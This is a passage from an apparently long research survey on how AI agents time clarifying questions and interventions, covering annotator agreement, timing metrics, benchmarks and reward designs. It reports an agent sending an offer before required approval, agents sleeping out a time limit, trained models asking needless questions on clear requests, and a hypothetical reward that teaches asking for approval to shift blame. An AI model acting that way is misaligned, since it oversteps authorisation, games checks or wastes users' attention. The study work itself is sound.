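Modgil also had language models judge each action and compared their flags with one annotator's using the F1 score, which is twice the number of matching flags divided by the total number of flags from both sides. The abstract gives scores of about 0.17 to 0.40, but excluding cases with no matches, the scores in the results table run from 0.09 to 0.22. GPT-5.4 mini never flagged anything. In the best case, Claude flagged 13 actions for reflection and matched 2 of the annotator's 5, for an F1 of 4/18 = 0.22. An earlier run with the same settings scored 0.545.

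The annotators wouldn't have done much better by this measure. Scoring them against one another gives F1 scores of 0.43, 0.26 and 0, even if a flag for any type of intervention counts as a match. A model's low F1 is therefore weak evidence that it judges timing badly.

The study covers only one trajectory, so it shows that people can disagree widely about timing, but not how much they usually do. Moving a single flag onto an action that another annotator had flagged would nearly double alpha, to 0.09. To reach 0.667 with the same number of flags, the annotators could disagree about only 8 actions instead of 23. Unclear instructions may have caused some of the disagreement, because one annotator at first flagged 53 of the 56 actions and had to start again with a clearer brief. Alpha also counts flags on neighboring actions as complete disagreement, even if both annotators were reacting to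 the same problem.

Modgil tested triggers that interrupt an agent when a running estimate of its "frustration" passes a threshold. Across five runs, they fired on 39 to 83 percent of actions, too often to identify a particular moment to interrupt. The first version of the paper attributed this to agents building up frustration faster than it faded. An erratum withdraws that part of the explanation, because the software never applied any fading in these tests and none of its rules could lower the estimate. The firing rates are still correct, but they are evidence about this monitor rather than about agents. The separate results on human disagreement are unaffected.

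Even if annotators agreed perfectly, their labels would record only when they thought someone should step in, not whether stepping in would have helped.

### The Perfect Timing Score

Labels can also come from what people do. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded when users took over from a web agent, then had models predict those moments. Accuracy is a poor measure for this task because users intervened at only about one step in seven, so a model that never predicts an intervention is right 85.3 percent of the time.

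Their alternative, the Perfect Timing Score (PTS), gives each real intervention a score of

PTS = σ(*I* − Σ *αd*ᵢ²) / σ(1), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

*I* is 1 if the model predicts the intervention at exactly the right step and 0 otherwise. Each *d*ᵢ is how many steps before the intervention a false alarm came. The penalty *α*, which has nothing to do with Krippendorff's alpha, is 0.2. The printed formula gives these scores:

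| Model's predictions | Value inside σ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hit, no false alarm | 1 | 1.00 |
| Exact hit, one false alarm two steps early | 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Exact hit, one false alarm three steps early | 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −0.8 | 0.42 |
| Miss, one false alarm one step early | 0 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.2 | 0.62 |
| No predictions at all | 0 | 0.68 |

A model that never predicts an intervention would thus beat one that raises a false alarm three steps early and then finds the right step. But Guo and colleagues report 0.000 for never predicting an intervention, so they must have scored misses differently. They don't state the rule, and their appendix only tests other values of *α*. Misses can't always score zero either, since an untrained Llava model that caught no interventions still scored 0.017.

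These results would fit a rule that gives zero if the model has predicted nothing by the time of the intervention and uses the printed formula otherwise. Llava's many false alarms would then push most of its scores close to zero. The rule also fits the low score of 0.151 for a model that predicts an intervention at every step. That model scores 1 if the user intervenes at the first step, but less than 0.01 if the user first intervenes at the fifth, after four false alarms.

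Even with this correction, a miss with one false alarm just before it would score higher (0.62) than an exact hit with one false alarm three steps early (0.42). The score also penalizes false alarms more the earlier they come, but penalizes a late prediction no more than making no prediction for that intervention. This may be reasonable for predicting when a user will take over, but it is a poor guide to when an agent should ask. In Gulati and colleagues' experiment, early answers usually helped at least as much as late ones. The score also treats the user's timing as correct, though users may take over later than they should.

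### Effect on the outcome

Researchers can do without timing labels if they control the timing themselves and measure the result. Gulati and colleagues did this by supplying missing facts at fixed points. Another method is to save a run at time *t* and continue it both with and without an intervention. The effect of intervening is then

Δ(*t*) = E[result | intervention at *t*] − E[result | no intervention at *t*].

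Anthropic used this method when it restarted its security exercises with edited records. Both branches have the same history, so the task's difficulty and the agent's earlier mistakes can't explain the difference between them.

The method takes many runs, because a language model can continue the same record in different ways. Suppose 60 percent of runs succeed with the intervention and 40 percent without it. With 20 runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 15 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes 192 runs of each kind. Testing every action in a 56-action trajectory with that precision would take more than 21,000 runs. Researchers must also restore every file and message to its earlier state, so the method works in a simulation but rarely in a live company.

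Researchers can also create a problem at a known moment and time the agent's response. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) took tools away from agents mid-task. When the agents could ask a supervising model for help at any time, they recovered in 92 percent of cases, with an average delay of 1.67 steps. When the supervisor instead checked on them at fixed intervals, more frequent checks led to more and faster recoveries but cost more. However, a missing tool is easier to notice than a wrong guess about fiscal quarters, which produces no error message.

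A test that scores only the final result can miss needless interruptions, as INT-BENCH showed, and steps taken in the wrong order. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades what an agent does along the way. The agent spends a simulated workday in one of 60 occupations, with language models playing its colleagues. In one task, it is a television programming director who must not offer an advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager agrees. GPT-6.2 Astra waited for approval in one run, but in the other two it emailed the offer too soon, though the same email would have been fine after the manager agreed.

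GPT-6.2 Astra did best overall, passing 68.2 percent of single runs. It completed 84.0 percent of tasks at least once in three runs, but only 50.0 percent all three times. The 50.0 percent figure matters most for timing, since an agent can't take back a premature offer by doing better on another attempt. The scores also cover other conduct, such as keeping confidences. They probably understate how agents do in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development.

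Barres and colleagues also had five models grade runs without the list of specific checks, and four of the models missed more than half of the failed runs. This is stronger evidence than Modgil's single trajectory that a model judge needs to be told exactly what to check.

Tests with simulated users leave out much of what makes timing hard. These users typically reply at once, know the answer and have nothing else to do. They don't lose track of their own work when the agent interrupts, or start approving requests without reading them. The colleagues in CoworkerBench are more realistic because they can withhold information or refuse a request. But their turns take no simulated time, so the agent never has to wait while a colleague thinks about a question.

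### Total cost

The total effort a task takes includes the person's as well as the agent's, but researchers have to decide which of the person's time to count. On a set of standard web tasks, Guo and colleagues found that users spent an average of 24 seconds per task acting and the agent spent 93. Users also had to watch the agent for mistakes, so each task took 117 seconds of their time if watching counts and 24 if it doesn't. When asked whether they had finished faster than they would have alone, users gave a neutral average answer of 4.05 out of 7.

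Measuring timing also requires deciding how to weigh the user's attention against delay. Suppose one agent asks four questions that take eight minutes of the user's time and finishes in 30 minutes. Another searches for most of the answers itself, takes two minutes of the user's time and finishes in an hour. If a minute of attention counts as much as three minutes of delay, the totals are 3 × 8 + 30 = 54 and 3 × 2 + 60 = 66, so the first agent did better. If it counts as much as ten, the totals are 110 and 80, so the second did better. The two agents tie when a minute of attention counts as much as five minutes of delay, and users will differ on whether their attention counts for more or less than that.

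Even a carefully chosen total can miss approval fatigue, because each needless request takes only a few seconds.

### Tests with a running clock

Most agent tests pause the environment while the model thinks, so an agent scores the same whether it takes a second or ten minutes to decide. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a simulated smartphone whose clock keeps running. In one task, the agent messages colleagues to ask who will order a cab, and must order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. It passes only if it acts within a set time window.

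GPT-5 with high reasoning effort passed 69.2 percent of Gaia2's tasks that test carrying out a series of actions, but none of those that test timing. When the researchers stopped counting its thinking time, its timing score rose to 34.4 percent. Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1 to 26.7 percent. Slowness explains many of the failures, but both models still failed most of the timing tasks without that delay. Some of these tasks also required several actions at nearly the same moment, which the test software couldn't fully support.

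Newer models do better, although few recent scores are available. As of June 2026, Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* listed nothing submitted after September 2025, and its best timing score was 8.5 percent. In October 2026, Feng and colleagues reported that, working alone, Gemini 3 Flash scored 25.0 percent and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 28.1 percent. With their system for coordinating several agents, Gemini's score rose to 37.5 percent and DeepSeek's did not change. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 32 timing tasks, so Gemini's gain would be four tasks. Neither model is among the strongest now available.

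Gaia2's clock includes the time a model takes to respond, so a faster server can raise a model's score. CoworkerBench avoids this by advancing its clock 30 simulated seconds for every turn, so a missed deadline reflects poor judgment or a poor order of work rather than slow hardware. But the clock also advances only 30 seconds when a model thinks for ten minutes, so the test can't detect an agent that thinks for too long. CoworkerBench's clock is better for comparing judgment, while Gaia2's is better for choosing a product to use today.

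A third kind of clock counts the tokens, or small pieces of text, that a model generates. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used three video games that advanced after a fixed number of tokens. An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 when it had 32,000 tokens per step but 0.05 when it had 4,000, because it was acting on plans for a situation that had already changed. Adding a second model, which read the unfinished plan and reacted to the latest state of the game, gave scores of 0.90 with 32,000 tokens and 0.58 with 4,000. Counting tokens makes results independent of hardware while still penalizing long thinking.

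Some of the weakness comes from training in environments that pause while the agent thinks. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small model on the games Frogger and Snake. When trained on games that paused, the model lost at least 97 percent of its reward under high time pressure. When trained with a running clock, on gradually faster games where it saw changes as they happened, it lost 18 percent on familiar tasks and 31 percent on unfamiliar ones. These simple games have no user to ask, so they test only whether an agent can balance thinking against acting.

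### Agents' sense of elapsed time

An agent that waits ten minutes for a reply has to track how much time has passed. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this by telling agents to work on a task for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 percent of the requested time in 63 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4 percent. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times as long, Sol 5 times and Fable 1.9 times. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the requested time.

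An agent can finish on time without using the time well. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. The longest time limit gave the same score as the shortest on nearly two-thirds of tasks. Fable's early stops may therefore have been sensible on many tasks, even though they broke the instruction.

The agents were worse at predicting how long a task would take. Their forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and most were too high. This matters when an agent must decide whether it can finish a report by noon or should warn the user now. Judging which of two tasks will take longer may be no easier. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) finds that models did no better than chance at this when the more complicated-looking task wasn't always the slower one.

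Estimating time already spent was much easier, but only because the agents could read timestamps and other clues in their records. Sol's estimates of how long it had worked were typically wrong by a factor of 1.07 with these clues and 5.4 without them. For Fable and Astra, the factor without clues was about 2.6. In the negotiation experiments in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), telling models how much time remained changed the outcomes, which also suggests that models often fail to track time themselves.

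Models have some sensitivity to time. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) reports that they can relate the amount of text they produce to elapsed time, and that they give shorter answers of similar quality when a user is in a hurry. But responding to a user who says "quickly" is easier than noticing that an hour has passed without a reply.

In AgentTime, a tool that reported elapsed time made agents' estimates almost exact, but an agent must also act on that information. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tests whether agents look up information again once it may be out of date, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko note that agents kept failing this test even with timestamps. If a question has a ten-minute limit, it is therefore safer to have the software set a timer and notify the agent when time runs out than to rely on the agent to check the clock.

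## Training agents to time their actions

Software can notify an agent that ten minutes have passed, but the agent still has to choose whether to wait, ask again or go ahead. Developers can try to train the model to make this choice well. Ordinary training may work against this, because it usually scores either a single reply or a finished task.

### What ordinary training rewards

Developers commonly fine-tune language models on preference data, in which people compare two replies to the same message. Training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. For one such data set, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), annotators judged only the last reply in each conversation, so they never saw how the conversation would have continued.

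Suppose a user asks for last quarter's revenue. One reply gives a complete table based on calendar quarters, and the other asks whether the user means calendar or fiscal quarters. An annotator who stops reading there may well prefer the table, because it would only become clear in the next few turns that the table covers the wrong months.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that this is why models ask so little. They used short factual queries that people interpret differently. For each query, a model wrote six clarifying questions, simulated users replied, and a model gave each user a final answer. The researchers ranked the questions by how many users got the answer they wanted, and trained the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. For comparison, they ranked the same questions with an existing reward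 model trained on 3.8 million preferences between single replies.

Ranking by outcome raised the F1 score of the final answers by 5.0 to 6.9 points across three models, while ranking by the single-reply reward model changed it by −0.6 to +2.4 points. This supports only part of the suspicion, because both rankings compared questions with other questions. The result shows that single-reply judgments are bad at picking a useful question, but it doesn't show that annotators prefer a guess to a question. The outcome ranking also used the correct answers, which the reward model didn't have.

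Zhang and colleagues had less success teaching a model when to ask. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer reached an F1 of 24.3, compared with 23.4 for choosing between the two at random with the same share of direct answers.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compares two replies to a user who wanted a function to split a text file into words. One reply guessed at the details and gave finished code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other asked what the user needed. A language model judging immediate helpfulness preferred the code, but the question scored higher when simulated later turns were included. Annotators can also rate whole conversations, as they did for *InterMT* (2025) after rating the single turns.

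Rewards for finishing a task have a different flaw, because an agent gets the same reward whether it succeeds after one question or ten. Many training tasks also involve no user, so an agent can't earn anything by asking. More training of this kind probably won't fix the problem, as Liu and colleagues concluded from their AgentAbstain tests.

### Copying when people step in

An alternative is to train a model directly on the moments when people intervene, as Guo and colleagues did. Their data set, CowCorpus, covers 400 web tasks. Twenty people each did ten standard tasks and ten of their own choosing, using a web agent they could pause or override at any step.

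The participants fell into four groups. Hands-off users rarely intervened, and hands-on users often did. Collaborative users stepped in briefly and handed control back, while takeover users stepped in late and usually finished the task themselves. The researchers then fine-tuned models on 1,247 steps. At each step, the model saw the history, the web page and the agent's proposed action, and had to output "ask" or "continue".

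The paper reports that prediction accuracy improved by 61.4 to 63.4 percent, but these figures are percentage points. Gemma 27B rose from 23.9 to 85.3 percent, and Llava 8B from 18.3 to 81.7 percent. Gemma's new accuracy only matches that of a model that always outputs "continue", so the F1 score for interventions is more informative. Gemma's F1 score rose only from 0.264 to 0.302, and a model that asks at every step scores 0.257. Training therefore mostly taught Gemma to stop asking all the time, and taught it much less about when to ask.

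When the researchers put their models into a working web agent, users rated it 36.8 percent higher than the earlier agent, averaged across six questions about usefulness, control and effort. Only 16 people took part, and only four of them had used the earlier agent, so most of the comparison is between different people. Users may also have preferred the new agent just because it prompted them less often. A comparison with an agent that prompted them equally often but at random moments would have helped test this.

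A model trained by imitation also learns to ask late if users tend to step in late. The labels may be unreliable too, as the disagreement among Modgil's annotators suggests.

### Scoring the rest of the conversation

CollabLLM rewards a reply for what happens after it. If *h* is the conversation so far, *m* a possible reply and *f* the turns that follow, the reward is

MR(*m*) = E[*R*(*h*, *m*, *f*)].

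*R* adds a score for how well the conversation met the user's goal to a rating of how engaging it was, then subtracts a penalty for its length. A second language model plays the user and continues the conversation several times from each possible reply, which gives an estimate of the average *R* for that reply. Training then favors the replies with better continuations. Wu and colleagues found that looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between quality and computing time.

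The paper compares Llama 3.1 8B, trained this way on writing, programming and mathematics, with the same model prompted to ask questions. One trained version solved 16.5 percent of the mathematics problems, compared with 12.5 percent for the prompted model, and its code passed 13.0 percent of the time, compared with 11.0 percent. The paper's average gain of 18.5 percent is relative to these low starting scores.

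The evidence from people is stronger. In one study, 201 participants each wrote a document with one of three assistants. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and reduced the time spent by 10.4 percent compared with the original model. But every participant had to take at least eight turns, so a needless question may have been less of a burden than it would be in ordinary use.

Training also made the model ask needless questions more often. On a separate question-answering test, it asked for clarification on 53 percent of ambiguous questions, up from 16 percent, but it answered 72 percent of clear ones directly, down from 90 percent. If 100 of 1,000 questions are ambiguous, that means about 37 more useful clarifying questions and 163 more needless ones.

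### Rewarding the choice to ask

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, reward the decision to ask or answer at each turn. They removed details from exam-style questions, listed what was missing, and had a judge model check each reply against the list. Their benchmark is called AskBench. Before the final turn, the rewards are:

- −2.0 for giving a final answer
- −0.8 for a question about nothing on the list
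- 0.8 for a question about some of the missing details
- 1.0 for a question about all of them

On the final turn, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1, and another question −2.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The model's accuracy on questions with missing details rose from 33.2 to 61.5 percent. It obtained every missing detail before answering in 67.9 percent of cases, up from 21.4 percent.

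On another set of tasks, the trained model asked for clarification on 94 percent of vague requests, up from 65 percent. But it carried out only 62.5 percent of clear requests without asking, while the original model did so for all of them. The published percentages fit a set of 17 vague and 8 clear requests, so the drop may reflect only three tasks. The rewards would still lead one to expect a drop, because every training question had something missing or a false claim to correct, and the model never practiced on a question that it should simply answer. Also, if a developer adds up the rewards over a conversation, two partial questions earn a total of 1.6, which is more than one complete question earns.

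The judge that gave the rewards also graded the tests. Checks with other judges suggested that its verdicts on final answers were stable, but some results are still surprising. For example, the model's accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions that left out no information rose from 65 to 94 percent, which better questioning can't explain.

### Near-identical examples

An agent also has to learn when to stop asking questions. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu et al., 2025) teaches this with pairs of conversations that differ in a single exchange. The researchers had GPT-4o simulate doctors questioning patients in 1,233 diagnosis problems. After each answer, they measured how often another model could make the right diagnosis from the conversation so far.

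The researchers looked for an answer that raised this success rate by at least 50 percentage points and labeled that conversation "stop". Then they replaced the last question and answer with a different exchange that left the success rate below 30 percent, and labeled that version "continue". GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each label, and the researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on the labeled conversations and explanations.

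For the quarterly report, a pair might consist of two trajectories that are identical up to the agent's last question. In one, the agent asks which months the first quarter covers, and the user answers. In the other, it asks about the font. The trajectories are equally long and both end with an answer, so the model can't tell them apart by either feature.

This matters because ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to stop once a conversation was long, whatever it contained. Training on pairs made the model much more likely to stop just after the crucial answer. It classified 84.9 percent of such conversations correctly, up from 56.7 percent before training. Adding the explanations lowered this to 66.3 percent, although the full method did best at choosing when to stop. Liu and colleagues think the explanations help the model generalize, partly because a simple classifier built on its internal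 activity was right more often (77.4 percent compared with 64.5 percent). The test set had about 31 conversations, so this is a difference of four conversations.

On unfamiliar skin conditions, the method still beat asking a fixed number of questions, but by a smaller margin. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than asking a fixed number. However, the labels depend only on whether the diagnosis is possible and don't account for how much each question burdens the patient.

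*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) extends controlled comparison to the choice of question. The method returns to one step of a recorded run, tries eight questions there, and continues the run to the end after each one. Since everything before that step is the same, the outcomes show which question was worth asking. A search system supplies the answers, so the comparison doesn't account for a person's time either.

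### Help on a budget

*Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to ask for help a limited number of times. When the agent asks, a stronger model chooses the next action. The agent does simulated household tasks, such as finding a toy that someone may have moved.

The method sets a price *r* for each request. Asking is worthwhile when

Δ*p* > *r*Δ*M*,

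where Δ*p* is the increase in the chance of success and Δ*M* measures the additional requests that asking now leads to. The researchers first ran the agent with help at random moments and recorded what followed. From these records they could calculate the best policy for any price, and how many requests it would make. They adjusted the price until that number fit the budget, and only then trained a model to follow the policy. Trying a new price takes minutes and needs no further help.

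The results on the harder tasks were as follows:

| When the agent gets help | Requests per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 30.0% |
| At random steps | 1.1 | 47.5% |
| When its chance of success looks low | 1.0 | 42.5% |
| Trained, high price | 0.4 | 47.5% |
| Trained, medium price | 1.0 | 62.5% |
| Trained, low price | 2.2 | 60.0% |
| At every step | 7.8 | 67.5% |

With one request for help per task, the trained agent did almost as well as one that had help throughout. The test used 40 tasks, so the five-point gap is two tasks. Asking whenever success looked unlikely worked badly because the help improved the agent's position only briefly. The agent then took over, got stuck and asked again.

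The calculation also underestimated how often the agent would ask for help. When the penalty for asking was low, it predicted 1.1 requests, half the actual number. This error hardly matters when the helper is another model, but it does when the helper is a person who has agreed to one interruption per task.

### Setting the prices

Researchers have put a price on questions for at least a decade. In *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (2016), a simulated student earned 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, minus a fixed penalty if it had asked the teacher for help. A reward for an agent's timing can also include wasted work:

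*R* = *S* − *c*_Q*Q* − *c*_W*W*.

*S* is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise, *Q* is the number of questions and *W* the number of wasted steps.

Suppose the quarterly report leaves four points open. The agent's guess has a 40 percent chance of being wrong about the quarter, 15 percent about the currency, 5 percent about the template and 2 percent about the page size. For simplicity, assume that any wrong guess wastes 24 steps and lowers the chance of success by 0.5. If a guess has a probability *u* of being wrong, the agent should ask when

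*u*(0.5 + 24*c*_W) > *c*_Q.

The prices determine how sure the agent must be before it goes ahead without asking:

| Price per question | Price per wasted step | Asks if the chance of a wrong guess is above | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 60% | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.01 | 20% | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 7% | 2 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.7% | 4 |

If penalties of 0.15 per question and 0.01 per wasted step match what the user loses, an agent trained with the penalties in the top row asks too little, and one trained with those in the bottom row asks unnecessarily about the page size. Raising the penalty for a wasted step from 0.01 to 0.04, while keeping the question penalty at 0.15, lowers the threshold for asking from 20 to 10 percent, and the agent starts asking about the currency. The penalties of 0.05 per question and 0.01 per step come from *DialFRED* (2022), which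 trained an agent to ask questions while following instructions in a simulated environment. It penalized every step, wasted or not, and subtracted a further 0.1 for invalid questions.

A reward can set a threshold for asking that its designer never chose. *PACT* (2026), a system for robots that assist people over several days, gives 1 for correctly not asking, −1 for failing to ask, 1 − *c* for a necessary question and −*c* for a needless one. If a question is necessary with probability *q*, asking earns *q* − *c* on average and not asking earns 1 − 2*q*, so the robot should ask when *q* is above (1 + *c*)/3. Even with no penalty for asking (*c* = 0), it will ask only when the chance that a question is necessary exceeds a third. PACT also enforces a daily limit on questions.

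A fixed penalty for asking questions doesn't suit a user whose availability varies. Suppose the right penalty is 0.03 when the user is free, which is 80 percent of the time, and 0.40 when the user is on a call. The average is 0.104. If each wasted step carries a penalty of 0.01, an agent trained on this average asks whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 14 percent. The threshold should be 4 percent when the user is free and 54 percent during a call. As a result, the agent interrupts the call to ask about the quarter, and it never asks about the template, even when the user is free.

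It also learns nothing about waiting, because the penalty for a question is the same before and after the call. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* avoids this by penalizing delay separately. If notifying the person, answering and each period of delay all carry a penalty of 1, and the agent has nothing else to do, the average total penalty for a question is 4 when the person is available half the time and 12 when they are available a tenth of the time. An agent can learn from these penalties only if availability varies during training and the agent has some evidence of it, such as a calendar or the time since the last reply.

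### Users who leave things out

Simulated users, such as the one in the tests by Trinh and colleagues, are usually more helpful than real ones. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how an agent trained with such users performs with a less informative one. They kept the simulated user the same but replaced some of its sentences with "[inaudible]" before the agent saw them.

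An agent trained with complete user replies succeeded at 53.9 percent of retail customer service tasks, but at 41.2 percent when about 40 percent of the user's sentences were missing. An agent trained with incomplete replies did no better, succeeding at 39.2 percent. Telling agents that replies might be incomplete made them ask five times as often after a gap, but changed their success on booking tasks by less than two points.

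Asking once at the right moment helped more than asking after every gap. Bao and colleagues found 150 places in booking conversations where missing sentences seemed to contain a detail the task needed. Restoring those sentences raised success by 11 points. A single request to repeat, made there, recovered 41 percent of this gain, while asking after every gap recovered 12 percent. In the 105 cases the researchers confirmed on checking, the single request recovered 25 percent.

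Giving agents a bonus for asking the user to repeat something didn't teach them to ask. In 93 to 98 percent of the groups of attempts that GRPO, the training method, compares, the bonus added nothing to what the agent could learn from task success. GRPO also gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, so a pointless search in a successful conversation gets as much credit as a good question in that conversation.

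The researchers' method, STAGPO, gives credit to individual turns. Before each action, the agent writes a note on what the task needs, what information is missing and how it is trying to get that information. STAGPO then compares turns from different attempts when their notes describe the same situation. If several attempts reach a point where the date is missing, and those that ask do better than those that search, asking gets more credit at that point. With incomplete replies, STAGPO raised success on booking tasks from 72.0 to 76.8 percent for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 74.8 to 81.5 percent for a 4-billion-parameter one. On the retail tasks, the larger model scored only one point higher than an agent trained with a mixture of complete and incomplete replies.

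These users are still easier to handle than real ones. The word "[inaudible]" shows the agent where information is missing, but a real person who forgets to mention the currency gives no such sign. These users also reply every time, so an agent can't learn from them what to do when someone hasn't answered for an hour.

### Users who want different things

A single set of rewards and penalties also treats all users alike. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewarded agents for following each simulated user's preferences, as well as for completing the task and asking questions that take little effort to answer. They also rewrote precise instructions as vague ones to give the agents something to ask about, according to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026). On software and research tasks, the trained agents beat strong models, including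 GPT-5, by an average of 16.7 points, and they adapted to preferences that weren't in their training.

Developers can ask a simulated user for its preferences, but they have to infer a real user's from behavior, and they may have little data. Guo and colleagues trained a separate model for each style of user intervention except hands-off. The takeover group's data contained only 11 steps at which users stepped in, and the model trained on hands-on users predicted the takeover users' behavior better than the model trained on their own data.

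The people who most need a tailored agent may therefore provide the least data for one. Letting users limit the number of requests avoids some of this difficulty. Min and colleagues' method could use the same recorded runs to produce policies that allow one, three or ten requests. A user could then choose a policy without the developer having to guess how disruptive an interruption is for them.

### Asking to shift the blame

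An agent might also learn to ask because a question protects it from a penalty. No experiment seems to have tested this conjecture, but it is easy to write a reward that would have this effect.

Suppose an action succeeds 90 percent of the time. Success scores 1, failure scores −1, and asking first subtracts 0.05. The user approves everything, so asking never changes what happens. Acting without asking scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, and asking first scores 0.75, so the agent should act without asking. Now suppose that raters score a failure 0 instead of −1 if the user approved the action. Asking first then scores 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, so the agent learns to ask for approval even though asking doesn't help the user.

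To test whether an agent asks for approval just to avoid penalties, researchers could train two agents on the same tasks and excuse approved failures for only one. If that agent asks for approval more often than the other, but users' answers don't change its actions more often, it is asking the extra questions to protect its score. A developer can remove this incentive by penalizing failures equally whether or not the user approved the action. That might make the agent too reluctant to ask when the user would have caught a mistake, although the agent already earns the reward for success when a question prevents a failure.
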